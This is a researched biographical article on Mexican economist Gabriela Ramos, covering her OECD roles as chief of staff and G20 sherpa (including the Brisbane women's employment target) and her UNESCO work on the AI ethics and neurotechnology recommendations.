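# Gabriela Ramos: career at the OECD, UNESCO and after

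## Education and career in Mexico, to 2006

Gabriela Ilian Ramos Patiño (born 8 April 1964) is a Mexican economist and international official who became known through two jobs in Paris. Until 2020 she was chief of staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and its sherpa to the G20, where the governments of the largest economies coordinate policy. A sherpa negotiates a summit's texts before the leaders meet. She then ran the social and human sciences sector of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, while its member states negotiated and adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Mexico proposed her as UNESCO's next head in 2025, but she withdrew before the vote. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Gabriela Ramos*, she is now a research affiliate there and a senior fellow at the Institute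 for Artificial Intelligence Policy and Strategy.

### The OECD, UNESCO and their officials

The OECD is a Paris-based body of mostly rich democracies that produces data, policy advice and agreed standards. Bárcena Ibarra and Cormann (2024), in *Trigésimo aniversario de la membresía de México en la OCDE*, date its founding to 14 December 1960 and count 38 members. It makes no loans. According to Zomosa Signoret (2005), in *La participación de México en la OCDE, 1994-2002*, it also has no authority above national law and cannot punish a government that breaks a commitment. Members adopt texts by consensus. A declaration expresses political will, a recommendation is a formal commitment without legal force, and a decision is legally binding. Most of the organisation's influence comes from peer pressure. Governments examine one another's policies, the staff publish the comparison, and a country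 that compares badly is under pressure to explain why. An OECD official can commission a study that favours a tax and persuade delegations to move towards a particular wording, but she cannot put the tax into a budget and defend it in parliament as a finance minister can. She has no vote or electorate, and she does not speak for her own country.

UNESCO has many more members than the OECD and covers a broader range of subjects. It dates from November 1945, has 194 member states, and is known to many people mainly for its list of more than 1,100 World Heritage Sites. According to The Sunday Times (Sri Lanka)'s *UNESCO's front runner with a dynamic vision*, two bodies of governments run it, the General Conference and the Executive Board, and a secretariat under the Director-General carries out their decisions. The Board has 58 members. It nominates the Director-General, and the General Conference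 makes the appointment for four years, renewable once, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Candidates for next Director-General of UNESCO announced* (2025). An Assistant Director-General, Ramos's rank, is chosen by the Director-General rather than by a vote. She directs staff and prepares drafts, and governments then decide whether to adopt them and whether to act on them at home.

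This makes credit hard to assign. When an agreement goes through, the officials who prepared it, the diplomats who negotiated it and the ministers who approved it can all call it their work with some justification.

### Education

Ramos comes from the state of Michoacán. She took a degree in international relations at the Universidad Iberoamericana, a private university in Mexico City, and a master's in public policy at Harvard's John F. Kennedy School of Government, according to Mexico News Daily's *Meet the Mexican economist who could be the next head of UNESCO*. The OECD's 2020 biography, *Ms. Gabriela Ramos*, also lists a Fulbright scholarship and a Ford MacArthur fellowship.

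Neither degree is in economics, although newspapers and institutions routinely call her an economist. But she taught international economics at the Iberoamericana and at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México, another private university in the capital, before joining the OECD, and nearly every job she held up to 2020 was in economic policy.

### The foreign ministry and the OECD desk

Her government career began in 1988, when Mexico's foreign ministry invited her to join because of her academic record, according to Mexico News Daily. She became a member of the Foreign Service, the country's diplomatic corps. Cliffipedia's *Gabriela Ramos*, an unsigned and strongly promotional encyclopedia entry, next lists her as an adviser to the foreign minister and then to the budget minister, without dates or the ministers' names. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Gabriela Ramos* instead lists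 the second job as technical secretary to the budget minister. Mexico merged its budget ministry into the finance ministry in 1992, so she presumably held that job before then.

The record is more reliable from 1995. By Cliffipedia's dates, she was the foreign ministry's director for economic affairs and the OECD from 1995 to 1998. The OECD part of the job had only recently become substantial.

Mexico joined the OECD on 18 May 1994 as its 25th member, the first from Latin America and the first new one in more than twenty years. Until then, emerging economies had been invited to some of the committees, and their ministries could decline. Membership required Mexico to contribute to the budget and be examined by the other members. It also gave Mexico a seat in discussions of trade, tax, farming, the environment, education and science, among other subjects. López-Roldán (2024), in *Thirty Years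 and Countless Achievements*, describes the accession and the years just after it as one of the greatest efforts in Mexico's recent history to modernise its laws, regulations, institutions and statistics. He directs the OECD's office in Mexico City, which is a reason to discount the superlative, though the changes probably did require a lot of paperwork.

No single ministry could answer for all those subjects. The foreign ministry therefore led a permanent delegation in Paris whose main function, according to Zomosa Signoret, was to coordinate the other departments that wanted to use the OECD, chiefly those for the economy, finance, the environment and social development. The delegation corresponded with both the OECD and the foreign ministry in Mexico City. Ramos worked at the Mexico City end of that correspondence. A desk officer there has to find out, for example, what the finance ministry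 thinks of a draft code on capital flows, settle a national position and send it to Paris before the committee meets. This was good preparation for Ramos, who would later do the same work between governments.

Zomosa Signoret interviewed Mexican and OECD officials in 2003 and was critical of how Mexico had used its membership overall. She concluded that the government had never fully understood what the OECD was for, and that the OECD had not understood Mexico either, because it applied the same assumptions to Mexico as to its other members. Her criticism covers several administrations and does not single out any office, but it suggests that the coordination Ramos was doing in the mid-1990s never became a settled national strategy.

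In a July 1999 article for the magazine *Análisis XXI*, quoted by Zomosa Signoret, Ramos recalled that some of the press had taken accession to mean that Mexico was no longer a developing country. When the economic crisis came at the end of that presidential term, the same outlets questioned the membership because Mexico was not at the required economic level. Another Mexican writer, Leandro Arellano, recalled instead that the press had barely noticed. Ramos took over the desk just as the case for belonging to the so-called rich countries' club looked weakest in Mexico.

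### Gurría as foreign minister

Ramos ran the OECD desk at Mexico's foreign ministry from 1995 to 1998. José Ángel Gurría was foreign minister from December 1994 to the end of 1997, so she worked in his ministry for close to three years. He later led the OECD from 2006 to 2021, with Ramos as his chief of staff for most of that time.

The two also had at least one project in common, an OECD centre in Mexico City. Ardavín (2024) recounts in *Treinta años de América Latina en la OCDE* that Mexico dared to propose the centre when Gurría was foreign minister and the country had been a member for only two years. At the time, only Washington, Berlin and Tokyo had one. Gurría's speaker biography, HiCue Speakers' *Ángel Gurría*, also links the centre's creation to his time as minister. Such a proposal would normally pass through the OECD desk, and Ramos was running the centre four years after it opened.

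It is unclear how closely they worked together in those years, since a director in a large ministry may see the minister every week or hardly ever. If Gurría was the foreign minister she had advised, they had a personal tie, but it could just as well have been a predecessor. Given the overlap, he very likely knew her work by the time he was looking for staff in Paris. The overlap does not show that he got her the Mexico City job in 2000, when he had been finance minister for more than two years.

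### Portico

Ramos left the government in 1998 and became a founding partner of Portico, a public policy consultancy, where she stayed until 2000. The OECD describes the firm's business as "major environmental and social projects".

The only specific accounts of Portico's work are two poorly sourced claims on Cliffipedia. The first is that Ramos helped Mexico's electoral authority open presidential elections to Mexicans living abroad. Its reference is a post by Ramos herself on X, dated 2 June 2024, a quarter of a century after the event. The second is that she contributed to the campaign against a saltworks at Laguna San Ignacio, a whale sanctuary in Baja California, and it has no reference. Both causes were real and would suit a firm of the kind the OECD describes, but many other people worked on them, and Portico's contribution is unknown.

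### The OECD's Mexico office, 2000–2006

In 2000 she moved to the OECD as director of its Mexico City office. The opening lines of the Cliffipedia entry list her as chief of staff and sherpa from 2000, but the same entry later places her in Mexico until 2006, as other biographies do. Sources also disagree about when the office opened. Bárcena Ibarra and Cormann say it has operated since 1994, while Ardavín gives 1996. The 1996 date is more likely, because Ardavín once ran the office and his date fits the account of the proposal.

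The office is a branch of the secretariat and has no say over Mexican policy. Its staff promote the OECD's work in the region, circulate its studies and comparative statistics, deal with journalists and civil society groups, and seek joint projects with governments and parliaments. Ardavín, who took over in 2009, writes that he was the first director to come from the Paris secretariat, which means Ramos was appointed from outside it. She knew the Mexican ministries that the OECD wanted to reach.

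In August 2000, after a domestic dispute over how to take part in the OECD, Mexico closed the separate office of its delegation in Paris. It did not reopen the office until July 2003. According to Zomosa Signoret, the ambassador to France had to handle OECD business in the meantime, in addition to relations with France. This arrangement lasted for about half of Ramos's time as director.

Her title covered Latin America as well as Mexico, but the regional role seems to have been small at that stage, which is no criticism of her in particular. Mexico was the only Latin American member until Chile joined in 2010, and the OECD had no regional programme until 2016. Ardavín found its dealings with the region scattered and disorganised as late as 2013. When he arrived at the Mexico City office in 2009, he saw language and the region's unfamiliarity with the OECD as the two main obstacles to its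 influence on Latin American reforms. The office published seven titles in Spanish in 2008, two years after Ramos left. The team of more than twenty that López-Roldán describes dates from a later period.

Her biographies most often cite her work from these years on health and education. According to the OECD, she coordinated several reports on Mexico meant to advance reform in both fields, helped implement the Seguro Popular (a public health insurance scheme for people without cover), and helped establish the National Institute for the Evaluation of Education, which assessed Mexico's schools. She also developed an OECD forum in Mexico and launched *Getting it Right*, a series of policy reports. The OECD presents the series as a tool for changes of government, in which its specialists compare what has worked elsewhere and give the incoming government a set of proposals.

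Biographies of Ramos differ on how much she contributed to the two reforms. The OECD says she coordinated the reports, while the Harvard Club of Mexico's *Breakfast with Gabriela Ramos* says she "helped in the preparations" of them. The OECD credits her with helping to carry out the Seguro Popular, while Cliffipedia credits her with supporting its design, alongside the health ministry, and with the resulting coverage of 50 million people. Cliffipedia also says she helped set up the education institute after presenting Mexico's first results from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, in 2003. That order cannot be right, because the government created the institute by decree in August 2002.

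There is little evidence from outside her own circle, and it is unfavourable. Zomosa Signoret titled her section on the OECD's social policy activities in Mexico "neglected work and lack of understanding" (in Spanish). Her book stops at about the point where the Seguro Popular became law, in 2003, so she may have missed the OECD's best work there. Ministers and legislators probably made these reforms themselves, using arguments from OECD comparisons that Ramos put in front of them. Her contribution was useful, and presenting such comparisons was the purpose of her office in Mexico City.

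The World Economic Forum's *Gabriela Ramos* includes telecommunications among the reforms she supported as director of the Mexico office, but Mexico's big telecommunications reform came years after she left that post. López-Roldán dates the reform to 2013 and the OECD review behind it to 2012. Ramos had moved to Paris in 2006 to join the staff of Gurría, who became Secretary-General that year.

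## Chief of staff and G20 sherpa at the OECD, 2006–2020

Ramos worked in Paris for Gurría for fourteen years, but she probably did not become his chief of staff until 2008. In both the Boao Forum's 2016 biography and an OECD speaker's note that the Provincia di Trento published, the statement that she had been advising the Secretary-General "since 2006" comes directly after her later titles, so a reader can easily take 2006 as the starting date for all of them. The Org, a staff-chart website and not a strong source, also lists an undated period as deputy chief of staff. The most likely order is adviser in 2006, then deputy, then chief of staff and sherpa from 2008 until she left for UNESCO in July 2020.

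Ramos cannot have been sherpa to the G20 leaders much before November 2008, when they held their first summit. Until then, the G20 was a forum for finance ministers and central bankers. Gurría led the OECD throughout this period, although Mexico News Daily reports that Ramos became "director-general" at headquarters.

### The two jobs

A chief of staff at the OECD turns the Secretary-General's priorities into work for the rest of the organisation. Ramos's deputy helped her steer Gurría's agenda and manage Gurría's office and day-to-day operations, according to the OECD's *Juan Yermo*, an October 2014 biography of the deputy. Ramos also prepared the yearly meeting of ministers and oversaw the secretariat for relations with non-members. She supervised whole policy departments too, including financial and enterprise affairs in 2016, employment and social affairs by 2020, and education and skills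 at some point. This is why so many programmes are attached to her name, though the departments' specialists write the reports.

The sherpa's job was separate from the chief of staff's. *From Advocacy to Implementation* (Arabe, Boudjadja and colleagues, 2025) describes how member governments' sherpas coordinate the G20's negotiations and set the summit's agenda. The OECD is not a G20 member, and its sherpa attends without a vote. But the G20 has no permanent staff and its presidency passes to a new country every year, so someone has to supply data and keep track of what leaders promised at the previous summit.

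The work follows roughly the same cycle each year. The host government picks its priorities and asks the OECD and other organisations for papers. OECD specialists write the OECD's papers, and the sherpa takes them to the other sherpas and argues for particular wording, which the governments can accept or strike out. If the leaders adopt the text, they often ask the OECD to measure what happens next. That request matters a lot to the OECD, because it means the G20 will discuss the subject again the following year, with the OECD taking part.

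### The Brisbane target

The best-documented case is the promise on women's employment that G20 leaders made in Brisbane in November 2014. Australia held the presidency. In February the finance ministers had undertaken to lift the group's combined GDP by more than 2 per cent above its expected path over five years, and they needed policies that would add up to that. The OECD offered women's employment as one of them. It wrote two notes for the sherpas' meetings, one on reaching the growth target through a more gender-balanced economy and one proposing a "gender pillar" in each country's growth strategy. Both fed into OECD, ILO, IMF and World Bank's *Achieving stronger growth by promoting a more gender-balanced economy* (2014), a report for labour ministers meeting in Melbourne that September. (The ILO is the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work.)

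A country's participation rate is the share of its working-age people who have a job or are looking for one, and the gender gap is the men's rate minus the women's. In 2012 the gap ranged from about 7 percentage points in Canada to nearly 58 in Saudi Arabia. No single target in percentage points could suit both countries, so the four organisations proposed a proportional cut of 25 per cent by 2025. This meant a reduction of less than two points for Canada and more than fourteen for Saudi Arabia. The organisations also said that any common target would have to be modest.

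To estimate the effect, OECD staff projected each labour force to 2025, assuming that people would keep entering and leaving it at their average rates for 2003–2012. They then repeated the projection with the 2012 gender gap reduced by a quarter in every five-year age group. The second projection had 126 million more women in the labour force, about 64 million of them in India.

The labour ministers recommended the target, and the leaders adopted it on 16 November. The G20 (2014) communiqué kept the 25 per cent figure and the deadline, put the gain at "more than 100 million" women, and added the phrase "taking into account national circumstances".

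Susan Harris Rimmer, an Australian legal scholar, welcomed the target in Devpolicy's *A G20 for the people?* (2014) but thought it too narrow. She argued that the added phrase let governments avoid meeting it, that the leaders had said nothing about unpaid work or the pay gap, and that they had treated women as an economic resource rather than as people with rights. She conceded that the economic argument was a wise first step because it had the strongest evidence. The four organisations had warned the ministers that higher participation alone would not be enough, and had set out measures on pay, childcare and job quality. The leaders adopted the target but left out most of these measures. Labour ministers returned to pay and job quality in 2017, according to ILO and OECD (2023).

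Harris Rimmer reports that Gurría, speaking just after the summit, singled out three sherpas for pushing the target through to the end: Ramos, Caroline Atkinson of the United States and Heather Smith of Australia. His praise calls for some caution because Ramos was his chief of staff, but he also named two government officials, and the OECD's notes to the sherpas went through the channel she ran. Others deserve credit too, including two people Harris Rimmer mentions: Michaelia Cash, the Australian senator who chaired the ministers' meeting, and Margaret Kidd, who co-chaired the employment taskforce. UN Women Australia's *#25by25 a Welcome Sign of Things to Come* thanks Cash and another minister, Julie Bishop. The OECD's own 2020 biography says only that Ramos "promoted" the target, which seems right. Mexico News Daily's term "gender quotas" seems wrong, because the target doesn't require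 any employer to hire anyone.

### Did countries meet it?

The G20 asked international organisations, led by the ILO and the OECD, to measure progress, and the two have reported on it regularly since. Their 2019 report, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan published for the Osaka summit, found that there had been further progress but that not all countries were on track. Two years later, the G20 (2021) acknowledged that the pandemic had slowed progress.

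Nine of the 19 member countries had met the target by 2024, according to Kelsey Harris's calculation from ILO data in the Center for Global Development's *Closing Gaps, Opening Opportunities* (2025). They were Argentina, Australia, China, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The other ten had also narrowed their gaps, but none by more than Brazil's 16.6 per cent. Canada missed the target, although the 2014 report had described it as likely to succeed if recent trends continued. In China, women's participation fell slightly, and the gap narrowed only because men's fell further. Measured from 2014, when the leaders made the promise, only six countries had met the target.

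Harris also considers the aim of 100 million more women effectively met, since about 103 million joined the labour force between 2012 and 2023, not counting China and Saudi Arabia. This is less convincing, because the 126 million in the OECD's model were women beyond those expected to join under existing trends, while Harris's 103 million is the whole increase, including population growth. Around half of that increase was in India, where the total labour force grew by 112 million. Counting only women aged 15 to 64, as the model did, reduces Harris's figure to 93 million.

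Nobody can say how much of the narrowing the target caused. Governments cited it when they expanded childcare or wrote national plans for women at work, but some would have done so anyway. Its clearest effect is that G20 governments now have regular comparative figures on the subject, produced largely by the OECD and ILO.

In the G20's *Fancourt Declaration* (2025), labour ministers judged about half the countries to be on track and extended the deadline to 2030, keeping 2012 as the baseline. They also encouraged members to cut the gender pay gap by 15 per cent by 2035. The follow-up now looks less certain. The United States, which holds the 2026 presidency, has convened no working groups on labour or employment, according to IndustriALL, a global trade union federation. Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026), in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*, report that the heads of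 the IMF, the World Bank, the UN and other international organisations are missing from the guest list for this month's summit in Miami. The OECD has no vote in the G20, so it depends on the host wanting its papers.

### Women20

The Women20, or W20, grew out of the same promise. It is one of the G20's official engagement groups, through which people outside government advise the leaders. Its members are volunteers from women's organisations and other civil society groups. Each year they agree a list of recommendations and lobby the sherpas to include them in the leaders' declaration. Arabe and colleagues trace the group's origins to Australia in 2014 and date its official launch to Turkey's presidency in 2015.

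Arabe and colleagues also checked all 220 recommendations from the W20's first ten years against the G20 leaders' declarations and found that 74, or 33.6 per cent, had been adopted. The rate peaked at 64.7 per cent in 2019, under Japan's presidency, and fell to 22.2 per cent in 2024, under Brazil's. These figures are probably generous, because the study counted a recommendation as adopted if the leaders addressed the same theme, even by a different approach, and because the W20's South African delegation had commissioned it.

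Mexico News Daily lists the creation of the W20 among Ramos's achievements, but a biography published by the Lancet COVID-19 Commission says only that her work as sherpa contributed to it. Arabe and colleagues credit civil society leaders, who saw an opportunity in the Brisbane commitment. Ramos helped create that opportunity and, as a sherpa, was well placed to support the new group, but calling her its founder overstates her role.

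### Inclusive Growth and New Approaches to Economic Challenges

At home in the OECD, Ramos led two programmes that asked whether the organisation had been giving governments the right economic advice.

GDP can rise while most households gain little, so the Inclusive Growth programme's staff looked at who receives the gains, and at health and jobs as well as income. The programme's 2015 OECD report, *All on Board*, used a measure of living standards that combines household income with life expectancy and unemployment, and adjusts for inequality. Two countries with the same GDP growth can score quite differently on this measure. When a finance ministry asks how to raise growth, the OECD therefore also tells it which households a reform would leave behind.

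New Approaches to Economic Challenges (NAEC) began in 2012 as a review of why the OECD's models had performed so badly in the 2008 financial crisis. Standard models tend to assume that an economy returns to balance after a shock. NAEC brought in people who study economies as networks, in which the failure of one bank can spread to others, and it asked the OECD's departments to take each other's subjects into account. *Beyond Growth* (2020), by a group of outside advisers to Gurría, went further than most OECD publications, arguing that governments could no longer rely on growth to deliver sustainability, well-being, lower inequality and resilience, and should pursue each as a goal in its own right. This is partly a criticism of the OECD's own older idea of Inclusive Growth, although the advisers did not ask governments to give up on growth.

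Some biographies give Ramos a larger part in NAEC than others. The Boao Forum's 2016 biography describes her as "now overseeing" the review, which had started four years earlier, while the Trento note says she "launched and supervises" it. The Lancet COVID-19 Commission's biography also credits her with publishing *Systemic Thinking for Policy Making* (2020), a NAEC report edited by William Hynes, Martin Lees and Jan Marco Müller. She clearly ran the programme for years, though the ideas were mostly other people's. She also protected it at the top of the OECD, which it would have needed because it criticised the organisation's own models from within.

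### The gender strategy and Business for Inclusive Growth

The OECD's main text on gender, a Recommendation on gender equality in education, employment and entrepreneurship, predates Brisbane. Members adopted it on 29 May 2013, after a year of negotiations across eleven committees. Costa Rica, Latvia and Russia, then non-members, also signed up. The Recommendation covers much of what the Brisbane target omitted, including paid leave for fathers, harassment at work and the pay gap. Accounts of Ramos's role vary. According to a 2016 description, she "supports the Secretary General when launching" the gender initiative, but according to the Albert Shanker Institute's biography, written after she had moved to UNESCO, she had been leading the gender strategy. Both may be true of different years. She argued for the strategy in public, for instance in a January 2019 column for Project Syndicate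 with Mario Pezzini on the OECD's new data tools.

Ramos received Forbes Excellence awards in 2017 and 2018 for her work on gender, and the policy website Apolitical named her one of the 100 most influential people in the field in 2018 and 2019. France had made her a chevalier (knight) of its Order of Merit in 2013 for strengthening its relations with the OECD.

In 2019 Ramos extended the inequality agenda to companies by launching Business for Inclusive Growth, with the backing of the French presidency of the G7. It brought together about 40 multinationals that pledged to reduce inequality, respect human rights in their supply chains and make their workplaces more inclusive. The pledge was voluntary and the companies chose their own projects, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of what changed for their workers.

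### Tax and artificial intelligence

The tax reforms were bigger than any of these programmes, and her part in them is harder to see. In the project on base erosion and profit shifting, the OECD and G20 set out to stop multinationals from booking their profits in places where they do little business and pay little tax. At Brisbane the leaders endorsed the first seven of the project's fifteen actions, along with a standard under which governments automatically send each other details of bank accounts held by foreigners. According to the OECD's *Brisbane, Australia, 15-16 November 2014*, Gurría told them that the move towards transparency had already prompted voluntary disclosures worth €37 billion in extra revenue. Campaigners objected that poorer countries outside the OECD and G20 had too little say in the design. In 2016 the OECD responded by opening the follow-up to any country willing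 to apply the minimum standards.

Mexico News Daily counts the G20 tax reforms among Ramos's achievements. As sherpa she would have helped to keep tax reform on the leaders' agenda and in their communiqués, which mattered, but she did not design the reforms. The OECD's tax centre, under Pascal Saint-Amans, did the technical work, and finance ministers did most of the bargaining.

Much the same is true of the OECD AI Principles, which member governments adopted in May 2019, two and a half years before UNESCO's Recommendation. They ask that AI systems benefit people, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent and secure, and have somebody accountable for them. An expert group did the preparatory work, and the OECD's digital policy committee took the text forward. A month later, G20 ministers meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, adopted principles drawn from it, extending the OECD's wording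 to China, Russia and other non-members. Ramos most likely made a difference at this stage, because bringing OECD texts into the G20 was the sherpa's job. The labour ministers cited the G20 principles again in their 2025 declaration.

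## Assistant Director-General at UNESCO, 2020–2025

Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, announced Ramos's appointment in a 2020 note, *Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences (SHS)*. The sector she took over covers economic inequality, gender equality, young people, sport, racism and the ethics of science, according to the World Economic Forum's biography of her. She also led the Management of Social Transformations programme, which helps governments use social research in making policy, according to the International Science Council. Much of this continued her work at the OECD. She had less experience with the ethics of technology, although she had probably helped bring the OECD AI Principles to the G20.

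*Leading UNESCO with inclusiveness, innovation and impact* (Kandaramage, 2025), a profile of Ramos as a candidate to lead UNESCO, reports that the sector's budget grew by 143 per cent under her and that its team expanded. The significance of the budget growth is hard to judge without the starting sum.

Ramos most likely left between late July and the end of October 2025, though some accounts wrongly end her term in 2024. Kandaramage described her as holding the post on 25 April 2025, and Oxford Policy Pod's *Shaping the AI we want* (2025) still introduced her as Assistant Director-General on 23 July, although the hosts may have recorded the episode some weeks before they released it. By 31 October, UNESCO (2025) was giving the title to Lidia Brito, who had run the natural sciences sector since 2023.

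*Interview with Gabriela Ramos* (2025) seems to contradict this. It appeared in the January–March 2025 issue of *Development Cooperation Review*, with a footnote describing her as the former Assistant Director-General. But in the interview she talks about her five years at UNESCO and her candidacy, so the issue probably came out well after its cover date.

### How governments made the Recommendation

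UNESCO began working on AI ethics in 2018, and its advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology completed a preliminary study in 2019. That November the General Conference told the Director-General to prepare an international standard "in the form of a recommendation" and to submit it two years later. So before Ramos arrived, member states had already decided that there would be a global text and that it would not be legally binding.

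Azoulay set up a group of outside experts in March 2020. They met online because of the pandemic and worked from late March to early May. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) is dated 15 May, when Ramos was still at the OECD.

UNESCO then consulted a wide range of people and organisations, and the experts revised their text. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is dated 7 September, about two months into Ramos's term. The Director-General next submitted a draft to a special committee of technical and legal experts for negotiation between governments, according to Kaushik's *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021). The committee approved UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) at its second session, on 25 June 2021. The General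 Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November, according to the adopted text, although UNESCO's web page *Ethics of artificial intelligence* gives the date as 24 November.

Ramos's sector was the secretariat throughout. Its initials begin the reference numbers of the drafts, and its address is on the back of the printed Recommendation. Secretariat staff normally organise the consultations, sort the comments for the experts and help delegations find wording they can all accept. This gives them real influence over a long text, because few delegations have time to follow every paragraph. But Ramos could not change the mandate, the experts wrote the drafts, and governments could strike out any line. She probably had the most influence on the wording between the summer of 2020 and June 2021.

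The World Economic Forum's statement that Ramos oversaw the development and adoption of the Recommendation is fair, although development began before she joined UNESCO. A speaker biography for MWC Barcelona, a telecoms trade fair, overstates her role by calling her the "architect" of the standard.

Biographies also disagree about how many countries adopted it. Kandaramage and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative both say 194, but UNESCO had 193 member states in November 2021, the number given in the United Nations Development Programme's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not among the countries that adopted the text because it did not rejoin UNESCO until 2023.

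### What the Recommendation contains

The published version of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has 141 numbered paragraphs. Governments chose not to set a single definition of AI, since any definition would have to change with the technology. The Recommendation covers systems that process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, at every stage from research to disposal.

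The text starts with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make the values more specific:

- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight
- transparency and explainability
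- responsibility and accountability
- public awareness and literacy
- governance that includes all the groups affected and adapts to change

Most of the text then covers what governments should do in eleven policy areas. Two are about method (ethical impact assessment and the governance of AI), and the others are data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being. The chapter on gender is consistent with Ramos's earlier career, though this does not show that she added it.

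The rules on responsibility show how a principle becomes advice to lawmakers. Under the principle of human oversight, it should always be possible to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. The policy area on governance applies this to liability law and adds that "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves". Legal personality allows a company to own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. If an AI system had it, the business that built or used the system could argue that the system was liable for any damage, even if the system owned nothing to pay with.

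The best-known line is that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse accordingly. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported in 2021 that the document "bans" both practices, and quoted Ramos calling such technologies invasive and an infringement of human rights. She named no country or company. "Bans" is inaccurate, because the document is voluntary and uses the word "should". Governments also left both terms undefined, so a state with cameras on every street can claim that it is fighting crime and that the sentence does not apply to it.

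Some lesser-known provisions remain relevant. A year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, governments agreed that people should easily be able to tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system imitating one, and should be able to refuse the interaction and ask for a human. They also wanted guidelines for chatbots and companion robots, and research on how long-term interaction with AI affects children.

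### What it obliges a state to do

The recommendation legally requires very little of member states. The General Conference recommended that they apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", with new legislation if they need it. UNESCO's constitution also requires each member to put a new recommendation before the competent national authorities within a year and to report on what it has done, but these duties are procedural, and a government can meet both without changing anything.

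No court can penalise a state for ignoring the Recommendation, and companies have no legal duty to follow it unless a government passes a law requiring them to. But governments agreed that the text cannot replace or weaken their existing obligations, so a surveillance programme may still be illegal under a human rights treaty or national law. When the Recommendation was adopted, Azoulay said that it gave member states the responsibility to apply the framework, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

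### Readiness assessments

The main practical follow-up is the readiness assessment, a questionnaire-based review of how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. Governments had included the idea in the text because they knew they were starting from very different positions. UNESCO's staff developed the method in 2022 with a group of outside experts. They began by breaking the Recommendation's broad subjects into more concrete indicators, according to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*. UNESCO launched the assessment in Prague on 13 December 2022, at the first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI.

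Ramos had more control over this stage than over the drafting, since governments had asked for an assessment tool and left her staff to design it. According to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*, the assessment covers whether a country's existing laws and policies are adequate and whether its public servants and institutions have the technical skills to carry them out. Countries volunteer for the assessment, which also covers areas such as education, the economy and infrastructure.

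Chile was the first country to finish an assessment and publish its report, according to ILIA, an index of AI in Latin America. UNESCO hired a Chilean consultancy, Foresight, which worked directly with the government and completed four phases in less than a year. Ramos said in her 2025 interview that a Chilean minister learned from the assessment of significant gaps in the country's data privacy laws, and that Chile reformed them "thanks to that process". This is her favourite example, but it overstates the assessment's role, because Chile's Congress had been considering a new data protection bill since 2017, years before the assessment, and passed it in 2024. The report may well have given legislators another reason to finish.

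Countries have continued to publish AI readiness reports since Ramos left. *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found that the country was working on AI ethics guidelines and on laws covering personal data and cybersecurity, but that it had no finished national AI strategy and there was some fragmentation among its institutions. India's report, published in February 2026, drew on consultations with more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

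The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2026 profile of Ramos gives the latest count, more than 80 countries. ILIA had earlier counted about 50, including 14 in Latin America, and Ramos gave a figure of 70 in 2025. These totals include countries that are still partway through, so they show how many governments are interested, not how many have changed a law.

### Does a voluntary standard do anything?

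One criticism of the Recommendation is that, because it is not binding, it will restrain only those who already intended to behave well. Ramos partly conceded this in the 2025 interview, saying "Maybe we're not yet governing the big global platforms", but added that UNESCO had produced solid guidelines and was working with many of those companies.

More broadly, she argues that the alternative is often no agreement at all. She says that governments cannot be forced to do what they do not want to do, and that a universal agreement will not be ambitious if major powers oppose it. She thinks it is better to go ahead with willing countries and let others join when they see results. She points out that nobody had to attend the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, "but everyone came".

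This is a decent answer for governments. A ministry with no AI law and few specialists gets a list of what is missing, and officials who already wanted a law can use the list in an argument with the finance ministry. It is a poor answer for the companies that build the most capable systems. Some of them want to help shape the rules, as Ramos says, but that doesn't mean they will obey them, and attending a conference is even weaker evidence that they will.

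The fourth forum met in Riyadh in September 2026. Yang (2026) reports in *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* that UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, told the forum that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI. Nearly five years after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, the forum was still looking for ways to put its principles into practice. The president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority said that countries should share common principles but fit their policies to their own priorities and cultures. The Recommendation leaves them free to do that in every area, including surveillance.

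### The neurotechnology standard

Neurotechnology covers devices that record or alter activity in the brain and nervous system. Some help people who have lost movement or memory, and regulators usually treat these as medical products. UNESCO was more worried about consumer goods, such as headbands and earpieces, that track sleep or heart rate and also collect neural data. It warned in October 2025 that companies could sell such data without restriction. That overstates the problem in places with a general privacy law, such as the European Union.

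UNESCO's *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025) dates the project to 2019 and credits Azoulay with launching it. Member states decided in November 2023 to prepare a recommendation, and Azoulay convened 24 experts to draft it, according to UNESCO's *First Meeting of the Ad Hoc Expert Group*. Governments negotiated the text in Paris from 12 to 16 May 2025. The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025) reported that they agreed unanimously on the final draft. The General Conference, meeting in Samarkand, adopted it on 12 November. Like the AI text, it is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

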